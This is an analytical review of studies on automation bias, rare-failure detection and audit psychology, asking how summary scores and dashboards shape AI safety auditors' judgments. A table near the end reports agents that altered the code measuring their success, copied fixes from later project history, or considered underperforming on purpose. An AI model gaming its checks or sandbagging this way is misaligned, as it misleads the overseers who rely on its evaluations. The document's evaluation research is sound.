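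*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that research in several industries has found that audits make an organization's claims more credible than self-reporting does. This added trust is often reasonable, since an outside auditor has less reason to hide bad news. But readers may respond more to the existence of an audit than to its contents. In *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*, Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues ran survey experiments on election audits with 2,000 Americans and found that how officials conducted an audit mattered much more to people than what it found, unless it had uncovered exceptionally large errors.

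Voters mainly want to know whether an election result is legitimate, so they may be right to dismiss a few small errors. But an auditor can't dismiss the five datasets that model B destroyed.

### When more trust is a mistake

The main objection to applying these experiments to auditors is that following the AI was often the right choice. In the second half of Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, participants' own first answers were right 62.8% of the time and the model's 80%. Participants would therefore have improved their scores by always switching to the model's answer when the two disagreed. If a high stated figure led them to switch more often, it helped them answer more questions correctly.

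The participants were also mostly members of the public or students, making one small prediction at a time with little at stake. An auditor has more knowledge, more time and a stronger reason to be careful. Stated accuracy is enough for someone predicting the outcome of a date, but an auditor also has to judge how harmful the model's mistakes could be.

An increase in trust is therefore not enough to show that people trust a model too much. He and colleagues use two measures that separate good reliance from bad:

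adoption of correct advice = times the person switched to a right answer / times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

resistance to wrong advice = times the person kept a right answer / times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Ideally, a summary would increase readers' acceptance of a model's correct answers without lowering their resistance to its wrong ones. In practice, acceptance of correct answers often rises as resistance to wrong ones falls, even among professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a supporting citation was associated with a rise in 46 physicians' adoption of correct advice from 34% to 77% and a fall in their resistance to wrong advice from 92% to 35%. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found that explanations increased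 308 participants' reliance on both right and wrong answers, though giving sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, applied a similar test to stated accuracy. They analyzed results from 94 participants recruited at universities, who judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on about 93% of pairs throughout, but the screen gave its accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown. The researchers' statistical model implies roughly these success rates for a typical participant and pair:

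| Accuracy on the screen | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 73% |
| 70% | 94% | 79% |
| Unknown | 95% | 80% |

The 95% label was close to the truth, but people were worse at catching the AI's mistakes when they saw it than when they saw the 70% label. Overall performance hardly differed between the labels because the AI was seldom wrong. Per 1,000 pairs, people shown the 95% label would give about nine more correct answers where the AI was right and about five fewer where it was wrong. Whether that counts as too much trust depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The 95% label does more harm than good if missing one of the AI's mistakes is more than about twice as harmful as wrongly rejecting its advice. These estimates are rough because each participant saw only three or four wrong predictions per label.

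Of these experiments, this one is the closest to an auditor's problem, but it treats every AI mistake as equally bad. A direct test of over-trust would change the score without changing the danger. Suppose researchers added 10,000 easy tasks without file access to model B's test, and B passed them all. Its pass rate would rise from 99% to 99.5%, but it would be just as likely to destroy data when working with files.

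The researchers could show one group of auditors the original score and another group the new one, explain to both what the tasks involved, and ask how likely B is to destroy data in its next 1,000 file tasks. The earlier estimate implies a probability of about 39%. If the auditors' trust were justified, both groups would give similar answers. If those who saw 99.5% gave a lower probability, the score would have increased their trust without giving them any reason to think the files were safer.

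## Whether auditors check less when they have a summary

The third premise of the case against dashboards is that people who have a summary look at less of the evidence behind it. Experiments on stated accuracy don't test this, because they test whether people accept a model's answers. An auditor could trust model B because of its 99% pass rate, still open its hundred failures, and find the five runs that destroyed data. Under this premise, the pass rate does harm only if auditors open fewer runs than they would without it.

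### Omission and commission errors

Much of the early research on this problem used flight simulators. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes two errors that automation bias can cause. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the software did not flag it. They make a commission error when they act on a wrong output, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

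An auditor makes an omission error if they never learn that B destroyed data because the dashboard didn't show it. They make a commission error if they read a transcript of B wiping a database but recommend B anyway because it ranks first. Omission errors are probably the bigger danger for auditors, because dashboards usually don't give instructions, while cockpit software often does.

Two other habits look similar. Complacent people pay too little attention because everything seems to be going well, which can happen without any software. People who anchor on a number shift their own estimate toward it, even if they then check the evidence carefully. Relying on a summary can also be sensible, because checking takes time. Skipping B's 9,900 passes is probably reasonable, but an auditor who also skips the hundred failures saves little more time and misses the most important evidence.

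### When a cockpit aid stays silent

In Skitka's first experiment, 80 students used a simple flight simulator. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for 100 events that required a button press. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six other times. Skitka had warned these students that the aid could make both kinds of mistake, and that the gauges and map were always right.

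| | Number | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid worked | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it, a very large difference (d of about 1.5). Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges and map contradicted them, and almost a quarter followed all six. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they could not make that error.

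On average, the students believed the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. But those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether the aid helped. Students with the aid did worse than those without it when it failed, but they were five ahead across all 100 events. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes what appears to be the same study and reports that people without the aid did better. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cites the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

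The aid prevented about 11 errors per 100 events and caused about six, so it did more good than harm unless the errors it caused were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as those it prevented. For an auditor, overlooking five destroyed datasets could easily be that much worse than misjudging how often a model misnames files.

The experiment is a less certain guide to what auditors would do without a dashboard. Students without the aid could watch every gauge and missed hardly any of the six events, whereas an auditor without a dashboard would have 10,000 transcripts and no idea where to start, and might give up after a few dozen. The students with the aid stopped watching gauges they would otherwise have watched, but most auditors would never have read most of the transcripts anyway.

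### Data scientists with and without charts

Data scientists resemble AI auditors more than students in a simulator do, because they also have to decide whether a model is fit for use. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used one of two popular tools that chart how much each fact about a person, such as age or education, affects the prediction. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise and asked a question related to each.

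| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| 10% of high earners had their age replaced with 38, the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer appeared under three names | 1 of 11 |
| The data recorded education twice | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours fell into arbitrary groups | 3 of 11 |
| The data came from 1994 | 10 of 11 |
| There were too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

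The average participant noticed fewer than three of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The first four problems appeared only as oddities in the data or charts, and participants noticed them 11 times out of 44. They noticed the last two 18 times out of 22, probably because the questions pointed more directly to the problem. One question, for example, was whether a model trained on 1994 data would work today.

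Some participants noticed something odd and explained it away. One saw that being 38 seemed to increase a person's income more than being any other age and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it." On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. About two thirds rated the model as ready for use, but for each type of chart, no more than 5.6% could accurately explain the score on its axis. For about half of the respondents, the researchers had rearranged the labels so that the least important facts looked the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but their ratings of its readiness did not differ detectably from everyone else's.

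The charts were one reason people approved the model, but most of those who rated it highly relied on intuition from previous work. One wrote of the performance figures, "based on my experience with such numbers, I would deploy it." A safety auditor who has seen many models score 99% could reason the same way.

This study supports the second premise better than the third. It shows that trained readers can approve a model based on charts they don't understand, but it had no group without charts, so participants might have missed just as many problems without them. The survey respondents also couldn't explore the data themselves, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would have checked.

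In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a comparison group without ready-made charts. They asked 119 machine learning practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a similar income model. Everyone could see the model's accuracy. The 25 people in the comparison group had to write code or use optional hints to find out more, while the other groups had either fixed charts or interactive tools.

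| Ready-made charts | Average minutes on the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 59% |
| Fixed charts, simple model | 3.9 | 44% |
| Fixed charts, complex model | 4.6 | 42% |
| Interactive tool, simple model | 3.3 | 41% |
| Interactive tool, complex model | 4.6 | 42% |

People with charts spent about a fifth as long on the questions as people without them, and got about two of the five right instead of three. They wrote their own code and read documentation far less often, but were more confident in their answers. Kaur and her team attribute this to satisficing, or settling for an answer that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one.

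This is the most direct evidence for the third premise, but the difference in time exaggerates the effect. People without charts spent part of their 20 minutes producing information that the others already had. Their times also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 17 minutes.

The difference in accuracy is harder to explain away, though part of it may come from the design of the questions. Some wrong answers looked right on the charts, and people without charts had less reason to choose them. A misleading dashboard could cause the same kind of error, but the experiment can't show how often real dashboards do.

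Every group had the accuracy figure, so the experiment tested the effect of adding charts, not the effect of having a score. If the result carries over to safety dashboards, an auditor who has only a pass rate might investigate further than one who has the same pass rate and a page of attractive charts.

People found the interactive tools harder work than the fixed charts, used more hints with them and did no better, although Kaur and colleagues had expected the tools to encourage exploration. Many dashboards let readers click through from a score to individual cases, but auditors may not use that option.

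### When a model's workings distract from its mistakes

More information can also make people worse at noticing mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 members of the public in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model worked, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions.

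The first experiment also had a group with no model. On ordinary apartments, that group's estimates were off by an average of $331,000, compared with $232,000 to $248,000 for people with a model. People without a model did better on an unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. As in the flight simulator, automated help improved performance on common cases and worsened it on the rare ones where the software failed.

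In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings stayed closer to its price for an apartment it had greatly overpriced than people who saw only its prediction. The researchers had expected them to be better at correcting large mistakes. The apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The extra bathrooms made the model's price much too high, and anyone who could see the figure of $350,000 per bathroom had a clear clue as to why.

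The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where participants first priced every apartment on their own. The researchers suspected that the extra figures had distracted people from the odd layout, and that making their own estimates first had helped them notice it. So in the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual. The table shows the average estimates.

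| | Saw the model's workings | Saw only its prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| Warning that the apartment was unusual | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |

Lower estimates are better here because the model's price was too high. Without the warning, people who saw the model's workings gave estimates $110,000 higher than those who didn't. With the warning, the two groups' estimates did not differ. This result fits the idea that too much information distracted people, though the researchers did not record what participants looked at or how they reasoned.

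The result applies only partly to dashboards. The participants had every fact about the apartment on the screen and only had to notice the important one. An auditor who reads B's pass rate has to open a log before they can see the important fact. A crowded dashboard could make auditors less likely to open the log and less likely to notice what matters in it, but the experiments tested only noticing.

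### Short and detailed reports in financial audits

Financial auditors often rely on someone else's summary. When a company's accounts include a difficult estimate, the auditor may ask a valuation specialist to check it and write a memo. *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) describes earlier research in which auditors skimmed these memos for the conclusion, accepted it at face value, or failed to test the assumptions behind it. Other research found that auditors often made the opposite mistake and ignored specialists' work.

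Commerford and Holman tested whether a more detailed memo would change auditors' decisions. In their experiment, 98 audit managers with an average of seven years' experience reviewed an imaginary insurance company that had set aside $560 million for claims. A specialist put the right figure at $588 million. Some managers read that the specialist was a group of people, and others that it was an AI system. Some received a brief memo, and others the same memo with an extra section on the specific factors behind the forecast. Each manager then recommended an increase in the company's figure.

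| | Human specialists | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief memo | $19.2 million | $12.8 million |
| Detailed memo | $15.7 million | $16.7 million |

Managers given the brief memo gave much more weight to the human specialists than to the AI system, although the evidence was the same. With the detailed memo, there was no significant difference. Commerford and Holman conclude that managers judged the evidence by its source when they had little to examine and on its merits when they had more.

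The results are weaker than that conclusion suggests. Adding detail did not significantly change the recommendations for either source on its own. The difference in its effect between the two sources is significant by the usual test only if one assumes the direction in advance. The case also had no known correct answer, so the detailed memo may have made managers more consistent without making them more accurate. Because the experiment used only two versions of the memo, it can't show how much detail auditors need before they start to examine the evidence.

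Of the 112 auditors who completed the task, 13 finished in under 11 minutes, less time than a fast reader would need for the shortest version of the materials. Commerford and Holman left them out of the analysis. These 13 were volunteers in an online study and might read more carefully on a real audit, but their times show that experienced professionals can reach a verdict without reading everything they are given.

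A safety auditor who receives only "99%, rank 1" has even less to examine than the managers who received the brief memo. If auditors respond as those managers did, their verdicts may depend heavily on who published the score.

### What makes people check more

Studies of data scientists give mixed evidence on whether experience protects auditors. In the 2020 survey, people who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to rate the model as less ready for use, but some of the relationships were weak, such as the correlation of −0.17 between experience and confidence in the charts. In the 2024 experiment, Kaur and colleagues found no sign that experience stopped people from settling for a plausible answer. The two results are compatible if experienced people are more cautious in their ratings but no more thorough in their work.

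Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, compared how 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explored data about Titanic passengers, with charts of how a model predicted who survived. The participants then answered ten questions. Novices treated the charts as the truth and based their whole analysis on them. Experts started with their own ideas about the data, wrote code to test them and used the charts as one check among several.

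In a study by Naqvi and colleagues, novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and experts 74.2%. With so few participants, the difference could easily be due to chance. It may also reflect the questions, which tested how well people could interpret the model's outputs. Novices studied every chart closely, while experts often read one and skimmed the rest, and novices noticed some unusual cases that experts overlooked. Some experts also blamed the charting tool for problems that came from the data or the model, so they trusted the charts less when they should have investigated the problems.

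An experienced safety auditor might similarly be more willing to question a pass rate but quicker to decide that the remaining transcripts look like the first few. The study is too small to settle this. All its participants were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were early in their careers.

Accountability may matter more than experience. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making some of them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This comparison was made after the fact, so careful pilots may simply tend to feel accountable. Commerford and Holman cite an experiment on financial auditors that provides better evidence about motivation. Reminding auditors of their own interest in the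 work led them to consider more information and assess estimates better.

Pilots in the study by Mosier and colleagues also tended to remember seeing signals that were not there. Auditors may likewise misremember what they checked, so a record of which transcripts they opened would be better evidence than their own accounts. Even a conscientious auditor may be overruled, as when OpenAI released a model despite some testers' doubts.

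Time pressure probably reduces checking, but the experiments on data scientists do not show by how much. The 2024 study excluded urgent decisions by design because people who build models seldom have to make them. Auditors often have to make such decisions, since a company may have set a launch date before testing ends.

Simple reminders seem to do little. In a second experiment with the flight simulator, Skitka tested 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. She told some that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction. Neither measure significantly reduced errors of either kind, nor did adding a second person. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the experiment did not test whether a colleague whose only job was to check would help.

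Teaching students about omission and commission errors worked better, but only for commission errors. It reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but made no detectable difference to how many unannounced events they missed.

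## Whether reading individual cases finds rare failures

Skipping the transcripts does harm only if reading them would have changed the auditor's mind. The fourth premise of the argument against dashboards is that reading them would have done so, because the transcripts contain what the summary left out. This holds for model B, which destroyed data in five runs, because the log of such a run normally shows the damage. But the auditor has to open one of those five runs, recognize what happened, and draw the right conclusion about the thousands of runs they never open.

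### How many cases an auditor has to read

Suppose an auditor draws 100 of B's 10,000 runs at random and reads each one from start to finish. Each of the five severe failures has a 1% chance of being in the sample, so the auditor has only about a 5% chance of seeing any destroyed data. If the auditor reads a share f of the runs and recognizes a severe failure with probability r, the chance of finding at least one of the five is about

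1 − (1 − r × f)^5

| Runs read | Reader recognizes every severe failure | Reader recognizes 70% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 5% | 3.5% |
| 1,000 at random | 41% | 30% |
| 4,500 at random | 95% | 85% |
| All 10,000 | 100% | 99.8% |
| The 100 recorded failures | 100% | 99.8% |

Reading 4,500 runs at five minutes each would take 375 hours, and the auditor would find just over two of the five on average. Reading the 100 recorded failures, which include all five, would take a little over eight hours.

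The 99.8% is optimistic because a reader who overlooks one severe failure is more likely to overlook the next, and the calculation leaves this out. For example, a reader who doesn't know that a certain command deletes data would probably miss all five failures.

Reading the failures works because the grader has narrowed the search from 10,000 runs to 100, but it misses any harm in runs that the grader passed. Suppose B also destroyed data in five runs that ended with a correct answer. An auditor who read only the failures would miss all five, and one who also read 100 random passes would have about a 5% chance of finding at least one.

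### Overlooking a failure on the screen

The 70% in the table comes from breast cancer screening, where experts routinely look for something rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary work of 14 radiologists. They spread them over nine months, so only about 1% of the cases the radiologists saw had cancer, up from the usual 0.3%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one session, where half of the cases had cancer.

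The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session. Each of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic was found in the session by at least one of the six radiologists, and seven were found by all six, so the signs were visible. The settings also differed in that the radiologists knew the session was an experiment, but Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful.

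People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner brought it to wide attention in 2005 with an experiment on visual search. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that later experiments raised miss rates from about 10% to 30–40% just by making targets rarer. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why.

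A searcher can miss more targets because they have become worse at telling targets from everything else, or because they want more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates the two. If H is the share of targets a person reports, F is the share of harmless cases they wrongly report, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

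A higher criterion means more reluctance to report. Across the 62 comparisons, people became much more reluctant when targets were rare (a standardized difference of 1.80, with a 95% interval from 1.46 to 2.14), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The mammogram results only partly fit this pattern. The radiologists wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases in the session and 20% in the clinic, and their criterion was higher in the clinic (about 0.16, compared with −0.28 in the session). Their sensitivity was also lower in the clinic (about 1.4, compared with 1.8), though with only 50 cancers that drop could be due to chance.

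An auditor is therefore most likely to miss the ambiguous cases. If B overwrites a folder that may or may not have had a backup, an auditor who has just read 200 harmless runs will probably be more likely to judge it harmless than one who has just read three disasters.

The laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect on auditors. The effect was larger in experiments that told people after every search whether they had been right, and auditors seldom find that out. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, a sign that journals may have favored striking results. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people stretch the category to include milder examples. Judging transcripts somewhat resembles those tasks, so an auditor who finds no destroyed data might start to flag misnamed files.

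However, most of the experiments used targets that appeared in 2–5% of searches, while B destroyed data in only 0.05% of its runs. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analyzed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An auditor with a 27% hit rate who read all 10,000 of B's runs would on average spot one or two of the five severe failures.

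Experience doesn't seem to help much. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals. Most remedies don't seem to help much either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempts to reduce misses, which included slowing people down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also raised the number of false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of the misses among their 60 participants to wandering attention, which is likely to be a problem for anyone who has already read dozens of transcripts.

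None of these people were reading transcripts. A serious failure in a log may be easier to find than a faint tumor, because an auditor can search for words like "delete all". Auditors probably miss well under 30% of serious failures that are worded that plainly, but nobody seems to have measured the rate.

### What a clean sample does to an auditor's beliefs

An auditor who has read 100 harmless runs has learned about B from experience, while one who reads "5 runs in 10,000 destroyed data" has learned about it from a description. People treat rare events differently in the two situations. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues tested 100 students on six choices between gambles, three per student. One choice was between an 80% chance of 4 points, with nothing otherwise, and 3 points for certain. Half the students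 read the odds. The other half saw two unmarked buttons and could click them as often as they liked, seeing one random outcome per click, before making a choice that counted for money.

The gamble was taken by 36% of the students who read the odds and 88% of those who clicked. Across the six problems, the share who chose the option with the higher average payoff differed between the groups by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who read the odds chose as if rare outcomes were more likely than they really were, while those who clicked chose as if rare outcomes were less likely.

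This happened largely because the students stopped early, after a median of 15 clicks. In 78% of cases, they had seen the rare outcome less often than expected from its true odds. In one problem, 18 of 25 students never saw it.

If 1,000 auditors each read their own random 100 of B's runs, about 951 would see no destroyed data, 48 would see one case, and one would see two. A single case in 100 runs is 20 times B's actual rate. Every auditor's estimate of the rate would therefore be wrong, even though the average of all 1,000 estimates would be correct.

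Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, later analyzed more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but it persisted when the researchers almost eliminated sampling error. Some auditors might therefore give too little weight to destroyed data even if it appeared in their sample at its true rate. The size of the remaining gap at B's failure rate is unknown, because Hertwig and colleagues counted anything with a probability of up to 20% as rare, and their rarest outcome was 50 times as common as B's severe failures.

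These experiments are a problem for critics of dashboards, because reading a random sample of cases could leave most auditors more complacent than reading an honest description that mentions the rare outcome. An auditor who reads only "99% passed" knows no more about destroyed data than the 951 auditors whose samples included no case of it.

A count on a dashboard also differs from the odds in these experiments because it comes from a sample. Klingebiel and Zhu (2022), in *Sample decisions with description and experience*, argue that researchers had confused how people receive information with whether that information is a true probability or only a sample frequency. In their experiments, people's choices responded to how much confidence the sample justified. That suggests an auditor would correctly treat "5 in 10,000" as firmer evidence than "1 in 2,000".

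### Guessing about the cases nobody read

A reader who has understood every transcript in a sample still has to guess how the model behaves elsewhere. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make that guess. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments across 79 kinds of task.

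For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. A right answer about a television comedy, for instance, had no effect on their view of the model's arithmetic. When people did change their estimate, a program could partly predict the change from the text. For example, a wrong answer in chemistry made them doubt the model on metabolism.

These guesses affect how well a model does in practice, because people choose what to use it for. In the notation of Vafa and colleagues, a model f has a performance in use of

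Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h is the share of its work that consists of question x, and t is 1 if it answers x correctly and 0 if not. An ordinary benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. Here the mix depends on what people believe about the model.

A more capable model can do worse if people misjudge what it can do. In one example, the first model can do only arithmetic, and the second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. If people see that the first model is limited, they give it only arithmetic, and it gets everything right. If they assume that the second can also do single-variable calculus, and give it equal amounts of all three, it gets a third of its work wrong.

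To look for this in real models, the researchers scored how well people's beliefs matched eight models' answers. When a model was right, the score was the person's belief that it would be right. When it was wrong, the score was their belief that it would be wrong, multiplied by a weight α. A weight of 1 suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, and a weight of 99 suits one who wants to be 99% sure. The researchers then rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1. These are the scores for four of the models, where higher is better:

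| Model | Relies on it above 50% | Above 90% | Above 95% | Above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.494 | 0.396 | 0.390 | 0.388 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models for the relaxed user and worst for the strictest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence.

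The reversal is small, however. The score in the last column is close to people's average doubt about answers that were wrong, so people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right and Alpaca's about 61%. That difference comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and could be chance. The beliefs are also estimates from a language model trained on the survey, not decisions made by people deploying a model. The table shows more clearly that people were too confident about wrong answers from every model, large or small.

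An auditor could make the same mistake by reading 20 runs in which B tidied folders perfectly and concluding that B can safely clear out old backups. A model can succeed at one task and fail at another that is very similar. Llama-2 70B correctly worked out who was playing which position after some soccer players swapped places, but failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording.

### When one case counts for too much

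Auditors can also err in the other direction and let a single alarming transcript outweigh everything else. The 48 auditors who happen to see a destroyed dataset are at risk of this, as are those who stop reading when they find one. An auditor who reads B's runs in random order until the first severe failure, then divides one by the number of runs read, will on average get a failure rate almost eight times too high.

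Some evidence suggests that people react more to a model's errors than to its successes. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, the predicted chance that someone would change their estimate was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. This isn't necessarily a bias, because someone who expects a model to do well learns more from a failure.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined what people did after an AI recommendation contradicted something they were sure of. On the next task, they adjusted their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% the rest of the time. Most of this gap probably reflected who was answering, rather than one bad mistake making people trust the AI less, because stubborn people produced more of these contradictions. Once the researchers accounted for differences between people, rounds and recommendations, the gap shrank from more than 11 percentage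 points to 0.7, which could be chance.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks put people off using an AI more than errors on hard ones. People used the AI less when they had seen it make more errors, but whether those errors were on easy or hard tasks made no significant difference.

So there is little evidence that one vivid case outweighs a good record, at least for ordinary mistakes. None of these experiments included anything like a wiped database, which might have a stronger effect. Giving one case a lot of weight can also be reasonable. A single transcript is enough to show that B can destroy data, and a hospital with no backups may not need to know more. But it is a mistake to use that transcript to judge how often B destroys data, or to rank B below a model whose transcripts the auditor never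 opened.

### Choosing which cases to read

Reading cases at random is a poor way to find rare failures, so evaluators increasingly use targeted search, choosing cases they have reason to think contain failures. The simplest version is reading B's recorded failures. Expert testers, such as those OpenAI consults before a release, do something similar when they try requests they think a model will handle badly.

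Targeted search also makes severe failures easier to recognize. Severe failures make up 0.05% of B's runs but 5% of its recorded failures. If auditors behaved like the players in the game of illegal items, they would find about a quarter of the severe failures when searching all runs, but nine in ten when searching only recorded failures.

The right way to search depends on what the auditor wants to show. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that deletes databases. A few confirmed incidents are enough to establish that this happens, and with so few, a person can easily weed out false alarms, so the search should flag too much rather than too little. An auditor who wants to say how a behavior affects success rates needs a search with both few missed cases and few false alarms.

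In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, the researchers started with tasks that almost no agent solved and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively worse than weaker ones, since both patterns suggest a fault in the test. They also used AI judges to look for runs in which a simulated customer talked the agent into an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar benchmark scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. The ratio is rough because the comparison covers only 13 tasks, but the difference would matter to a company choosing a customer service agent.

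They also collected discoveries of runs that looked better or worse than they were from other groups' logs.

| What the score recorded | What people found in the logs |
|---|---|
| The agent solved a security challenge | It had found the answer in a blog post |
| The agent fixed a bug | It had copied the fix from the project's later history |
| The agent reported success | It had altered the code that measured success |
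| The agent failed the task | A tool it needed was missing or broken |
| The model answered honestly | It had first considered doing badly on purpose |

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) used Docent, a log-reading tool, to find shortcuts and recurring failures that accuracy figures did not show. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, now often supplements its success rates with transcript analysis. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that this has protected the institute from problems that would have undermined its claims about what models can do.

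These examples show that logs can contain important information that scores omit, but not how much of it a search finds, because they include only what people found. Most of them also concern whether a score measured capability correctly, and few involve harm on the scale of B's five runs.

An auditor can also look at cases similar to the one in question. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) tried this with 14 physicians and a model that sorted heartbeats into four types. The model was right 98.3% of the time overall but only about 70% of the time on the two rarest types, which made up 3.5% of the heartbeats and about 60% of the errors. When physicians saw which parts of a heartbeat had influenced the model, they often found reasons to accept wrong predictions. When they saw the most similar heartbeats from the training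 data, they were better at telling whether the case was truly ambiguous or the model had failed to learn the difference between types. The researchers watched a small group think aloud and did not measure accuracy, but the result suggests that a few well-chosen cases can explain a failure better than a display of what influenced the model.

### Having AI read the transcripts

A single run can now be too long for anyone to read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from AISI and the nonprofit Meridian Labs and demonstrates it on one attempt by an AI agent to produce a machine learning paper. The agent and the 79 sub-agents it gave work to generated about 13 million tokens, the word fragments that language models work with. A person reading at normal speed would need roughly 650 hours to read them all.

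Transect runs two kinds of search over a transcript. The first extracts recorded events, such as messages from a human operator, without using a language model. The second has one or more models label what the agent was doing at each stage, using categories the evaluator defined beforehand. Both sets of results appear on one timeline, and a reader can click from any label to the part of the transcript behind it. In the demonstration, the agents spent most of their effort on routine operations and on writing the manuscript, with little sign of sustained work on hypotheses, which a grade for the finished paper would not have shown.

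For B, the first kind of search could list every run that contained a delete command, including runs that the grader passed. It would miss runs in which B destroyed data by overwriting it. An AI judge that reads for meaning might catch those too, but it will make mistakes. If it read all 10,000 runs, caught 90% of those that destroyed data and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 105 runs, including four or five that did destroy data. A person could check those 105 in a day or so, which is far more efficient than reading runs at random.

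One objection to AI judges is that they bring back the original problem, because the auditor now trusts a label instead of a score. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behavior in a transcript is much easier than completing a long task, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still read transcripts well. That is plausible, but the auditor still doesn't know how much a given judge misses. Pilditch and colleagues are more cautious, pointing out that several judges may agree and all be wrong, and that evaluators can get different findings by changing the judge, the categories or the unit of analysis. Their tool labels a sub-agent's role from its instructions, which may differ from what the sub-agent did.

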